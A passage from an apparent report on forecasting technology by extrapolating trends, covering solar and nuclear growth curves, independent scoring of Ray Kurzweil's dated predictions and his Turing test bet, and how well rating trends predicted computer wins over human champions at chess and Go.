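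The thesis range implies different dates for solar to reach 13 PWh a year, the level at the range's lower end. If solar follows the bottom of the range, it reaches that level in 2050. To follow the top, it must keep growing for some time at about its long-run rate, which Wagenvoort puts at a doubling every 2.2 years. Growing from 1.9 to 13 PWh takes 2.8 doublings, so solar would reach that level in about 2030. A curve of his preferred shape that passes through the median forecast reaches it in about 2031.

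The forecast of 2031 therefore has a range of about twenty years, from one year earlier to nearly two decades later. This range is approximate because Wagenvoort's limits apply to each year separately, not to a single path over time.

The range for solar is wide because its ceiling is uncertain. Wagenvoort estimates that solar has reached between 0.3 and 14 percent of its ceiling, with a median of 2.2 percent. This estimate comes largely from where other technologies levelled off. He says it does not come from any visible slowdown in solar, whose growth he cannot yet distinguish from a noisy exponential. Wind power, which does seem to be slowing, has a much narrower range for 2050, from 4 to 17 PWh.

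Researchers who start from different evidence get very different answers. A team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden studied growth patterns in individual countries. Its central projection is that solar will supply about 20 percent of the world's electricity in 2050, according to North American Clean Energy's *Computational “Time Machine” Shows Solar and Wind On Track for 2°C Target*. The world generated 31 PWh of electricity in 2024. Even if that doubled, 20 percent would be about 12 PWh, just below the bottom of Wagenvoort's range.

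*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, a related study by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, suggests why. It argues that renewables do not follow ideal S-curves within countries. Growth is erratic at first, then accelerates briefly, but stops accelerating while the technology's market share is still small. The share then rises by a fairly steady amount each year, with occasional bursts. If the whole world behaved this way, yearly additions would stay roughly flat, as in the IEA's outlooks.

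However, world totals can keep accelerating after the first countries have stopped accelerating, because new countries keep joining in. Tankwa, in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, lists the level of aggregation at which people draw the curve among the common sources of error. The two groups disagree partly about how many countries have yet to take off, which a curve fitted to the world total does not show.

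### Nuclear power's interrupted growth

Growth can also stop at a level that the earlier data did not indicate. World nuclear capacity rose about eightfold in the 1970s, from roughly 16 GW to 135 GW, doubling every three and a third years. At that rate it would have passed 1,000 GW around 1990, but it was still below 500 GW in the mid-2020s.

The nuclear industry faced rising construction costs and tighter regulation. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the Chernobyl disaster followed in 1986. Wagenvoort treats nuclear power as a case of exogenous disruption, one caused by something outside the growth process. He uses it, along with shocks to the supply of other fuels, as a deliberately hard test of his method.

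The label makes sense in hindsight, but a forecaster in 1975 could not have used it. Wagenvoort's model is based only on how much people have used a technology in the past. It leaves out competitors and costs, so it could not have accounted for the rising cost of reactors, which was probably the best warning available. Solar looks much safer on that measure because module prices have fallen for decades, but its growth still depends on governments that can change subsidies, tariffs and planning rules. Wagenvoort expects such decisions to push the outcome towards one end of his range or the other.

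### Expecting a ceiling too soon, or none

*Limits to growth* (Hansen, 2017) examined wind and solar installations up to 2015, found that their growth rates were falling as a logistic curve predicts, and based a pessimistic forecast on this. Solar capacity then grew more than eightfold in nine years. The falling growth rates were evidence that growth was leveling off, but weak evidence because the data were noisy, and the standard fitting method may have made the ceiling look closer than it was.

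Ignoring the ceiling would have given a much more accurate forecast over that period. Someone who started from 500 GW at the end of 2018 and assumed a doubling every 2.2 years would have predicted 2.2 TW for the autumn of 2023, a little over a year too early. The path based on the IEA's scenario was twelve years too late. The comparison is slightly biased in the trend's favor, because Wagenvoort calculated the 2.2-year doubling time from data that run to 2024.

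The same trend gives absurd results further ahead. By 2050, solar would supply nearly 7,000 PWh a year, more than 80 times the useful energy the world consumes today. Solar would reach 80 PWh in about 2036, fourteen years earlier than in Wagenvoort's median forecast. For 13 PWh, the two dates differ by only about a year. If the ceiling is near his median estimate, a forecaster can ignore it for only the next two or three doublings.

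If the ceiling is near the low end of his estimates, growth has already begun to level off. Solar capacity doubled about every 2.8 years between 2018 and 2024, noticeably slower than the long-run average. This may be the start of the leveling off, or it may be temporary, like earlier slow periods after which growth returned to the trend.

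## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions

Forecasters of solar power disagree about how much capacity companies will have installed by a given year. Ray Kurzweil has gone further and published hundreds of dated predictions about what machines will do and how people will use them. Many are in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which has chapters on 2009, 2019 and 2029. The first two dates have passed, and several people have checked his predictions for them.

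### From computing per dollar to human-level AI

Kurzweil starts with the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. His graph begins with the machines that processed the US census of 1890 and runs through five technologies, of which the integrated circuit is the latest. He then estimates how much computing a human brain does. In 1999 he assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection:

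10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The hardware date is the year when the extended curve reaches this level at an affordable price. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (Future and Cosmos, 2019) quotes the resulting prediction that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would roughly match the brain. Kurzweil allowed another ten years for the software, which gives 2029.

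Kurzweil based the extra ten years on the resolution of brain scans doubling every year. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, he argued that scanning data was growing about as fast, and that models of the brain follow soon after the data. Engineers would then copy the brain's methods.

Kurzweil thinks the chain of S-curves behind this trend stays unbroken because each stall pushes researchers to find a replacement. He adds that storing or processing a bit takes so little material that physical limits will not matter until late this century. In 2010 he named three-dimensional chips as the successor to Moore's law. In his 1999 book, he had predicted more specifically that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a common kind of circuit by 2019.

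Chip makers still use silicon rather than nanotubes, and much of the later growth in computing per dollar came from graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Kurzweil correctly predicted that progress would continue after one approach stalled, but he was wrong about which technology would continue it.

### Projected and actual computing per dollar

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009. His prediction for 2019 works out to 5,000 times as much for the same money, or a doubling every ten months. He calls the growth doubly exponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. His later data imply the opposite, with a doubling about every sixteen months between 2005 and 2023.

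The table compares four of his hardware forecasts with what happened. A petaflop is a million billion (10¹⁵) calculations per second.

| Forecast | Lead time | Predicted | Actual | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 computer: a trillion calculations per second | 10 years | 2009 | 2008 with a graphics card, about 2019 without | 1 year early or 10 late |
| Top supercomputer: 20 petaflops | 10 years | 2009 | 2012 | 3 years late |
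| Supercomputer: 10 petaflops | at least 8 years | 2013 | 2011 | 2 years early |
| $4,000 computer (1999 dollars): 20 petaflops | 20 years | 2019 | about 2029, at the 2005–2023 rate | about 10 years late |

The last date is an estimate based on Kurzweil's latest value of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. Adjusted for inflation, $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $7,300 in 2023. At that rate, it buys roughly one petaflop, a twentieth of what he had predicted for 2019. Closing the gap would take 4.3 more doublings, or almost six years at sixteen months each.

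Kurzweil's two supercomputer forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. In 1999 he expected 20 petaflops by 2009, which was too optimistic. By 2005 he had evidently become much more cautious and expected only 10 petaflops by 2013, which was too cautious but had a smaller error. A forecaster who can revise a prediction every few years will do better than one who can't, but someone planning twenty years ahead has to rely on the original dates.

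The results also depend on what counts as a calculation. In 2019, Future and Cosmos compared the prediction with Apple's iMac Pro, a version of which did about 11 trillion calculations per second and cost over $10,000. That is less than a thousandth of the predicted level, but the iMac Pro was an expensive way to buy computing. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in January 2025 at $2,000, does about 105 trillion calculations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers. The full $4,000 in the prediction, adjusted for inflation, would buy enough of these cards to reach a fiftieth of the predicted level. If 4-bit calculations are counted instead, at Nvidia's most favourable rating, the same money would buy nearly two thirds of it. Language models run well on such low-precision numbers, but nobody knows which kind of calculation best matches what happens at a connection between neurons.

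Kurzweil's brain estimate has changed much more than the curve. It was 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1999 and 10¹⁶ in the mid-2000s, and in the 2024 radio interview he said a trillion, which may have been a slip. Taken at face value, the 2024 figure is lower than the 1999 one by a factor of 20,000, or about fourteen doublings, and his 1999 book expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level in 2009. Yet he kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI throughout. If that date followed from the curve and the brain estimate, a change this large should have moved it by more than a decade.

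### Kurzweil's own score

In his 2010 review, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. The first two groups total 127, which is the source of the often-repeated claim that 86 percent of his predictions were right. In an earlier tally, reported by IEEE Spectrum, he had divided the predictions into 108 and rated 102 of them, or 94 percent, entirely or essentially correct.

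Some of these successes are impressive. The first prediction on his list was that people would mainly use portable computers. Kurzweil cites the research firm iSuppli, which found that laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. That is very close to the year he had predicted a decade earlier. He also expected personal devices to store data in electronic memory with no moving parts, and by 2009 most music players did.

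Kurzweil accuses his critics of selection bias. He says one of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones but left out almost all of the 127 that Kurzweil counts as successes. He is right that a few hand-picked failures are weak evidence about the whole list. The same objection applies to admirers who repeat only the successes. To avoid this bias, people other than Kurzweil should judge every prediction by the same rule.

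### What independent judges found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, organised an assessment of 172 statements from Kurzweil's predictions about 2009 and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). Nine volunteers from internet forums rated the statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Each worked through them in random order, and one rated all 172.

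*Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* gives the volunteers' instructions. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, two years after the date in the book. It had to be clear enough that someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, and ambiguous statements got no benefit of the doubt. Obvious predictions still counted.

A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, rated 171 of the same statements. Its members could choose which ones to rate, so the results are less reliable. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 new volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. A software engineer made the harshest assessment in 2022, using Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which draws on several books. He required every part of a prediction to be true as written and left out predictions that were too vague to judge.

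| Judges | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Software engineer | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The remaining predictions in the first four rows are those that Kurzweil called partly correct or that the volunteers could not decide. The volunteers' percentages are shares of all ratings, not of predictions. The engineer objected to this for 2019 because scattered "true" votes can add up even if hardly any single prediction convinced most of the judges. When he averaged the votes on each statement and rounded to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 came out as true. The forum users may also have been unusually sceptical, or wrong about which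 products existed.

Armstrong considered even a 30 percent success rate much better than chance, since most specific statements about the future are false. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The engineer was less impressed because the successes tended to be safe bets, such as continued economic growth. The 2019 predictions that the volunteers agreed with most were similar. The top one was that an underclass would still be an issue, and the next was that people would use strong encryption while privacy remained a political problem. The second was a good prediction to make in 1999, but neither required extrapolating computing per dollar.

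### Five predictions under two readings

The gap between 86 percent and 7 percent comes partly from different sets of predictions, but mostly from how the judges read them. These are five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009:

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's reading | A literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with sharp displays range from the size of rings and pins to that of a thin book | Essentially correct: there were wrist computers and music players little larger than a credit card | Wrong: people did not use computers the size of rings or pins |
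| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | Essentially correct: a phone, camera, music player, headset, desktop and printer each contain one or more | Wrong: few people carried more than two or three, and most were not connected to each other |
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | Correct: cameras and music players are computers | Wrong: laptops had keyboards |
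| People commonly use telephones that translate speech | Correct by December 2009, when translation apps were popular | Wrong: the apps existed, but worked too poorly for ordinary conversation |
| A top supercomputer performs 20 petaflops | Off by a few years: IBM was building one for 2012 | Wrong: the fastest in 2009 managed about 2 |

Kurzweil objects that critics judge old predictions by today's marketing categories, and that a "personal computer" need not be sold under that name. On keyboards, he points out that the full prediction describes devices that make phone calls, browse the web and give directions. This describes a smartphone well, and would have been valuable to a reader in 1999. But most of the cameras and music players he counts did none of those things, and smartphones were still a minority of the phones sold in 2009. The prediction came true a few years late, once touchscreen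 phones had spread.

He also reaches a dozen computers more easily by counting each processor core separately. Nobody in 1999 would have understood the prediction that way, so it fails the volunteers' test of being useful in advance. The dispute over the translating phone is whether a product has to be on sale, popular or reliable. Speech translation improved gradually for years, so each threshold gives a different date.

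Dividing the text into more predictions can also change the score. Kurzweil predicted in one sentence of the book that there would be intelligent roads for long-distance driving, and in the next that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who commented under Armstrong's post marked the first false and the second true. That gives a success rate of 50 percent, although the two sentences together make one failed prediction about self-driving cars.

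### Late, early or never

None of these assessments measured how far off each predicted date was. Kurzweil says most of the predictions he missed came true only a few years late, which is about right for some, such as the supercomputer and the keyboardless computer. Few came true early, though the world chess champion was defeated by a computer a year before his deadline of 1998.

Other predictions came true much later than Kurzweil forecast. In 2020 another comment under Armstrong's post noted that several software predictions, including live captions and useful translation of ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. The commenter thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware and biology. This is awkward for his method, which gives the most precise dates for hardware.

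Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were mostly right by 2019. His predictions for 2019 should then come true around 2029 if he is always ten years early, or around 2039 if change takes twice as long as he expects. One set of predictions is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and neither explains the predictions that failed outright.

Many of the outright failures involved virtual reality. Thirty-four volunteers rated the statements about 2019, and five of the virtual reality predictions were rejected by everyone who rated them. These included phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Computing got much cheaper, but that did not provide comfortable headsets, realistic touch or a reason to wear the equipment all day. The prediction that most meetings would take place remotely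 did come true for many office workers in 2020 because of a pandemic.

Life expectancy is the clearest case of a predicted date that keeps getting later. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. In 2016 he gave 2029 as the date, which was thirteen years away instead of ten. American life expectancy had been rising by about a fifth of a year annually, and that record showed no sign of a fivefold acceleration. Kurzweil expected one because he believed medicine had become an information technology and would now improve exponentially.

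Kurzweil replies that the 1999 predictions were for decades rather than specific years. He adds that his critics thought the events were centuries away or would never happen, not that he was a few years early. This is a reasonable defence of his broad outlook, since someone who expected pocket computers with internet access in 2009 was better prepared than someone who expected none.

### The bet on 2029

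Kurzweil's best-known prediction has much clearer terms. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and with people and tries to identify the computer. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

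Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee of three, with one member for each side and a third in the middle, chooses three judges and three people for the computer to compete against. Each judge interviews all four candidates for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation in one trial. The candidates may invent life histories. To pass, the computer has to meet both of these conditions:

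- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The second condition is so strict that even a computer nobody could distinguish from a person would fail it in some trials, because its rank would be random. Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. They leave the details to the committee and allow changes if a rule turns out to be unfair or contrary to Turing's intention. Even a carefully written threshold therefore leaves some room for argument, though far less than a phrase like "commonly used".

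The long interviews rule out most claims that a program has passed the Turing test. In 2014 contest organisers announced that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed after fooling a third of its judges in five-minute chats. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

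The bet appears to still be open in late 2026. In September 2025, volunteer forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. On a related question, about the first long test with informed and hostile judges, the central forecast was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033. Although that range spans seven years, the central forecast is very close to the date Kurzweil chose decades earlier, which makes this prediction look much better than most of his others.

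Kurzweil could win the bet without predicting the right year, because the wager has a deadline but no earliest date. A pass in 2026 would win it three years early. His reasoning would also be partly wrong even if he won. He expected engineers to get the software by copying the brain region by region. Today's chatbots learned from enormous amounts of text, with hardly any help from brain scans, and the trend in scanning resolution had little to do with the date.

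In 2010 Kurzweil also discussed the possibility of losing the bet. In a film he was making, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor would then win the money but argued that his own vision would be "essentially correct", because Kapor's doubts were about centuries, not four years. Many people would agree with him about the vision, but the bet is about a date.

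### How other forecasters did

Kurzweil's record looks less unusual beside older forecasts. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, a panel assembled by Richard Albright judged that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications had come true, but fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggested that the successful forecasts had benefited from long, steady improvements in the underlying technology, such as those described by Moore's law. This supports Kurzweil's view that information technology is easier to predict, though the forecasts did not name a year and had a third of a century to come true.

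"Very likely" was also far too confident for the list as a whole. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, found it plausible that Kahn and Wiener had really been that overconfident, since there was no sign that either had practised matching probabilities to results. But it also found it hard to believe that they had expected 90 to 95 percent of such radical and specific forecasts to come true. Because they stated no probability, nobody can tell how overconfident they were.

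Science-fiction writers did no better. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes reviewed a study of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and called their collective record "mediocre" but not hopeless. The researchers who scored the predictions found that almost none named both a year and a measurable level. Such a record can show whether a writer had a good sense of the future, but not how many years off the predictions were.

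The most direct evidence on dates comes from a 2013 study in which Shannon Fye and colleagues compared technology forecasts made by different methods. Only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, which include trend extrapolation, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, but quantitative forecasts had more accurate timing. Forecasters in the study were about as likely to predict an event too late as too early, whereas Kurzweil's misses are mostly in one direction.

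Kurzweil's scores fit the finding that predictions are less accurate at longer lead times. Armstrong's volunteers rated 42 percent of his statements about 2009 as true or mostly true, but only 24 percent of those about 2019, which came from the same book and had twice the lead time. The two sets had different judges and covered different topics, so the drop is only a rough measure of the effect of lead time.

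The software engineer who reviewed Kurzweil also looked at ten other forecasters, and found that those who applied one big idea, such as Moore's law or environmental collapse, to everything did worst. The better forecasters knew a field in detail and examined their own mistakes. He was particularly impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the mid-1990s, in which executives foresaw that the web browser could become a platform for other software and threaten Windows. The executives had not extrapolated this from a trend, and they were too vague about timing for him to score the dates.

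## Chess and Go programs against human champions

If extending a trend can predict the right year for any capability, it should work for chess. The score of a match settles whether a prediction about it came true, whereas people can argue for years about one of Kurzweil's predictions. Chess ratings also predict results, so a curve of ratings tracks playing strength almost directly.

### What an Elo rating measures

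The system is named after its inventor, the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's rating rises after scoring more points than expected and falls after scoring fewer, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the formula for the share of points a player should score against an opponent rated d points lower:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

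A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent, and a 200-point lead means 76 percent. Strong club players become masters at a rating of about 2200, grandmasters need 2500, and the best players in history have passed 2800.

In the Elo system, the expected result of a game depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings. Each additional 120 rating points doubles the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's. A steady yearly gain in Elo is therefore an exponential trend in the player's odds against a fixed opponent. A program that gains 54 points a year doubles those odds about every 2.2 years.

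### Ratings up to 1997

The early ratings are guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found ratings of 800 to 1200 for programs of the 1950s and 1960s, but found no clear source for any of them. The later ratings come mostly from Regan's history.

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program, the first to play a full game | about 800 |
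| about 1980 | Chess 4.9 | 2050 |
| about 1983 | Belle and Cray Blitz | just over 2200 |
| 1988 | HiTech | 2400 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2552 |
| 1991–94 | Deep Thought II | near 2700 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2700–2850, depending on the estimate |

In broad terms, all of these programs looked ahead through the possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and chose the move that led to the best score the opponent could not prevent. A faster computer could look further ahead. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built Belle, played versions of it against each other and found that looking one move deeper, counting each side's moves separately, added about 200 rating points. Later tests found smaller gains beyond seven moves.

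One extra move of depth needed about six times as much computing, so doubling a program's speed added about 77 rating points. The Deep Blue team planned on 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase, or 73 per doubling. By any of these estimates, a program should score about 60 percent against an identical one running at half the speed.

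In Thompson and colleagues' data, computing power accounts for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. But software improved over the same decades, and a comparison across time cannot easily separate the two. They cite a test indicating that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. A LessWrong post, *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attributes only 30 to 50 percent of the gains between 2013 and 2021 to faster computers.

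### When a straight line would have passed the champion

In 1980 the highest human rating on record was Bobby Fischer's 2785. By 1990 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had reached 2800. The table extends straight lines to those levels. The 1980 lines join the ratings of the 1957 and 1980 programs, and the 1990 lines are fitted to the ratings of the best programs of 1957, 1980, 1983 and 1988. Each line appears twice because the 1957 rating is so uncertain.

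| Line fitted in | Rating assumed for 1957 | Points gained per year | Champion passed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 800 | 54 | 1993 |
| 1980 | 1200 | 37 | 2000 |
| 1990 | 800 | 56 | 1993 |
| 1990 | 1200 | 41 | 1996 |

Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat Kasparov in May 1997. The trend lines from 1980 miss that date by three or four years, 17 years ahead, which is much better than most of the forecasts in earlier sections. They are still not accurate to the year, and a doubtful rating for one program from 1957 shifts the predicted date by more than six years. American ratings had also drifted away from international ones, and several of the machines earned their ratings in American tournaments. A difference of 100 points between the two scales would shift the predicted date by about two years.

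### Dated predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Starting from a rating of about 800, a program would have had to gain nearly 200 points a year to do so. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 29 years after their deadline.

David Levy, a Scottish master rated 2380, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet, giving up only one and a half points to Chess 4.7 in the deciding match. In 1989 he played Deep Thought and lost all four games. Levy predicted the decade after 1968 much better than the founders of the field did, but he only had to predict that a computer would not beat him by 1978, not when one would.

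Kurzweil says his 1998 deadline comes from *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the late 1980s. His 2010 review quotes many passages from the book but not that one, so the original wording may have been looser. The date is a reasonable reading of the trend. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best programs had gained about 40 rating points a year since 1960. At that rate, a program that started from HiTech's 2400 in 1988 would reach 2800 in 1998. Starting from Deep Thought's rating instead gives 1994.

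Forecasts by the people building chess machines differed far more than the trend lines did. In 1990 Hans Berliner, who built HiTech, and his colleagues concluded that searching deeper without adding chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". In the same year Feng-hsiung Hsu and the Deep Thought team projected that a machine searching 14 or 15 moves deep would play at a rating of 3400. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two predictions, and a simple line through past ratings would have been more accurate than either.

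### What six games can show

Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). IBM then upgraded the machine heavily, and it won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. That score corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, but six games are far too few to measure a rating.

If Kasparov and Deep Blue had been equally strong, with half their games drawn, Deep Blue would have won a six-game match 39 percent of the time. Even if Kasparov had been 100 rating points stronger, Deep Blue would have won about one match in ten. Over the twelve games of their two matches, Kasparov scored 6½ points and Deep Blue 5½, although the machine was not quite the same in both matches.

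To get more information from the games, Regan compared every move with the choices of a strong later program. This method rates Deep Blue's play in the 1997 match at 2850, give or take 190 points, and Kasparov's at 2585, give or take 260. Kasparov probably played well below his usual strength. At the rates in the table above, 190 points is between three and five years of progress, so nobody can tell from the match alone which year computers became stronger than the champion.

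More games would have helped, but it takes about a hundred games to distinguish a 50-point lead from equality with reasonable confidence, and 50 points is only about a year's progress. According to Regan, people and computers played only in the low hundreds of serious games over forty years, with at most a dozen for any version of a machine. IBM retired Deep Blue after the rematch.

Later matches suggest that computers were not yet securely ahead. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. In 2005 a machine called Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. AI Impacts estimates that programs overtook the best human players in 2006, when the top program on a Swedish rating list reached 2902, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. That date is also uncertain,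 because the programs on the list mostly play one another and their ratings may not match the human scale.

The lines fitted in 1980 and 1990 are therefore between four years early and three years late for the first match victory, and six to thirteen years early if the threshold is a higher rating on the Swedish list. The difference between these ranges has as much to do with money as with the choice of threshold. The Swedish association tests programs on ordinary computers, while IBM built a supercomputer with hundreds of special chess chips. The champion lost in 1997 partly because IBM paid for that speed years before it was cheap.

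Many people had also hoped that chess programs would help explain human thought, which ratings didn't measure. Regan writes that computer chess began as a way to study the human mind and turned into a contest to get the most out of hardware and software. The trend in ratings predicted fairly well when computers would win at chess, but Deep Blue's methods shed little light on how people think.

### Go before AlphaGo

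In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround the most territory. Chess has 400 possible positions after each player has made one move, and Go has about 130,000, so looking ahead in Go takes much more computation. Positions are also harder to score, because every stone has the same value and a program can't just count pieces, as it can in chess.

The first Go program dates from 1968. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They remained weak until 2006, when programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays out many partly random games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that win most often, so it doesn't need a formula for scoring unfinished positions. According to Communications of the ACM,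 such programs soon played near the level of the best professionals on a small 9-by-9 board, but were only competitive with experienced amateurs on the full board.

Go players have ranks instead of ratings. Strong amateurs hold dan ranks, which go up to 9-dan on KGS, a server where people and programs played online. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen19, a leading program, as rising from 1-dan in 2009 to 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012. Extending that trend gives 9-dan in 2015.

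Forecasts for Go varied much more than those for chess:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Wait expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | perhaps 100 years or more | about 2097 or later |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's designer | 2007 | within 10 years | by 2017 |
| Bob Hearn, computer scientist | after 2006 | 32 years | after 2038 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | 4 years | 2015 |
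| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | about 10 years | about 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, games researcher | 2015 | at most 5 years | by 2020 |

Two of these forecasts extended a trend. Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, calculated that a program would need 32 years to beat any professional in an even game. He assumed that Monte Carlo search would not improve, but thought improvements might shorten the wait by a decade. Yamashita extrapolated from the programs' progress up to 2011 and expected them to pass the best humans in four years. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, judged Yamashita's forecast to be only one year off.

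In *Cracking Go*, Hsu (2007) correctly predicted the period in which a machine would reach championship level at Go, but he wrongly expected it to do so by brute-force search, as Deep Blue had in chess.

### AlphaGo's jump

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the British company Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan was far from the top of the world rankings, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. A version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played Ke, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

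AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo search but guided it with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples. One network picked out promising moves, so the search covered fewer of them. The other estimated who was winning, so AlphaGo didn't have to judge positions only by playing games out to the end. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games by human players and then had it play against itself.

David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, told Scientific American, in *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". How far ahead of the trend it came depends on which trend one uses:

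- On Yamashita's line from 2011, AlphaGo was on time or slightly late.
- Progress on KGS slowed after 2012. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan in January 2016, which is only about half a rank a year since 2012. At that pace a program would have reached 9-dan in 2020, four or five years after the match with Fan.
- Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had gained 84 Elo points a year on average since the 1970s. By the figures Brundage gives, the strongest AlphaGo of 2015 was at least 900 points above earlier programs, or about eleven years of progress at that rate.

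The last estimate is probably too high, because it combines ratings from two different scales. The second may be too low, because it relies on a program that had already begun to use neural networks. A reasonable estimate seems to be five to ten years ahead of the trend as it looked in early 2015. Other programs had not caught up by the summer of 2016. In a July forum thread, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, players were still arguing over whether Zen had beaten a professional who gave it a two-stone handicap.

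Part of the jump came from hardware. The largest AlphaGo of 2015 ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, while Brundage found no earlier program using more than about 36 ordinary ones. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing, so the increase in ordinary processors alone would account for roughly 425 of the 900 points. On its smallest hardware, AlphaGo was only slightly better than its rivals. But earlier programs gained less from each further doubling of computing, so they could not have matched AlphaGo just by running on more computers.

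### Why chess was easier to date

In both games, forecasters knew the threshold was beating the best human players, who were improving slowly if at all. It was harder to tell how far Go programs were from that threshold, because they earned their ranks against amateurs online and played professionals mainly with a handicap. That uncertainty could explain an error of a few years, but not the gap between a forecast of 2015 and one of 2038.

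A steadier input is probably not the explanation either, because chess and Go programs typically missed their trends by about the same number of years. Computing power accounts for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and only 49 percent in Go. For a given amount of computing, chess programs typically missed the fitted line by about 180 points and Go programs by about 400. But growth in computing added about 34 points a year in chess and 74 in Go, so a typical miss was a little over five years of progress in both. Farmer and Lafond similarly found that faster trends in costs were noisier.

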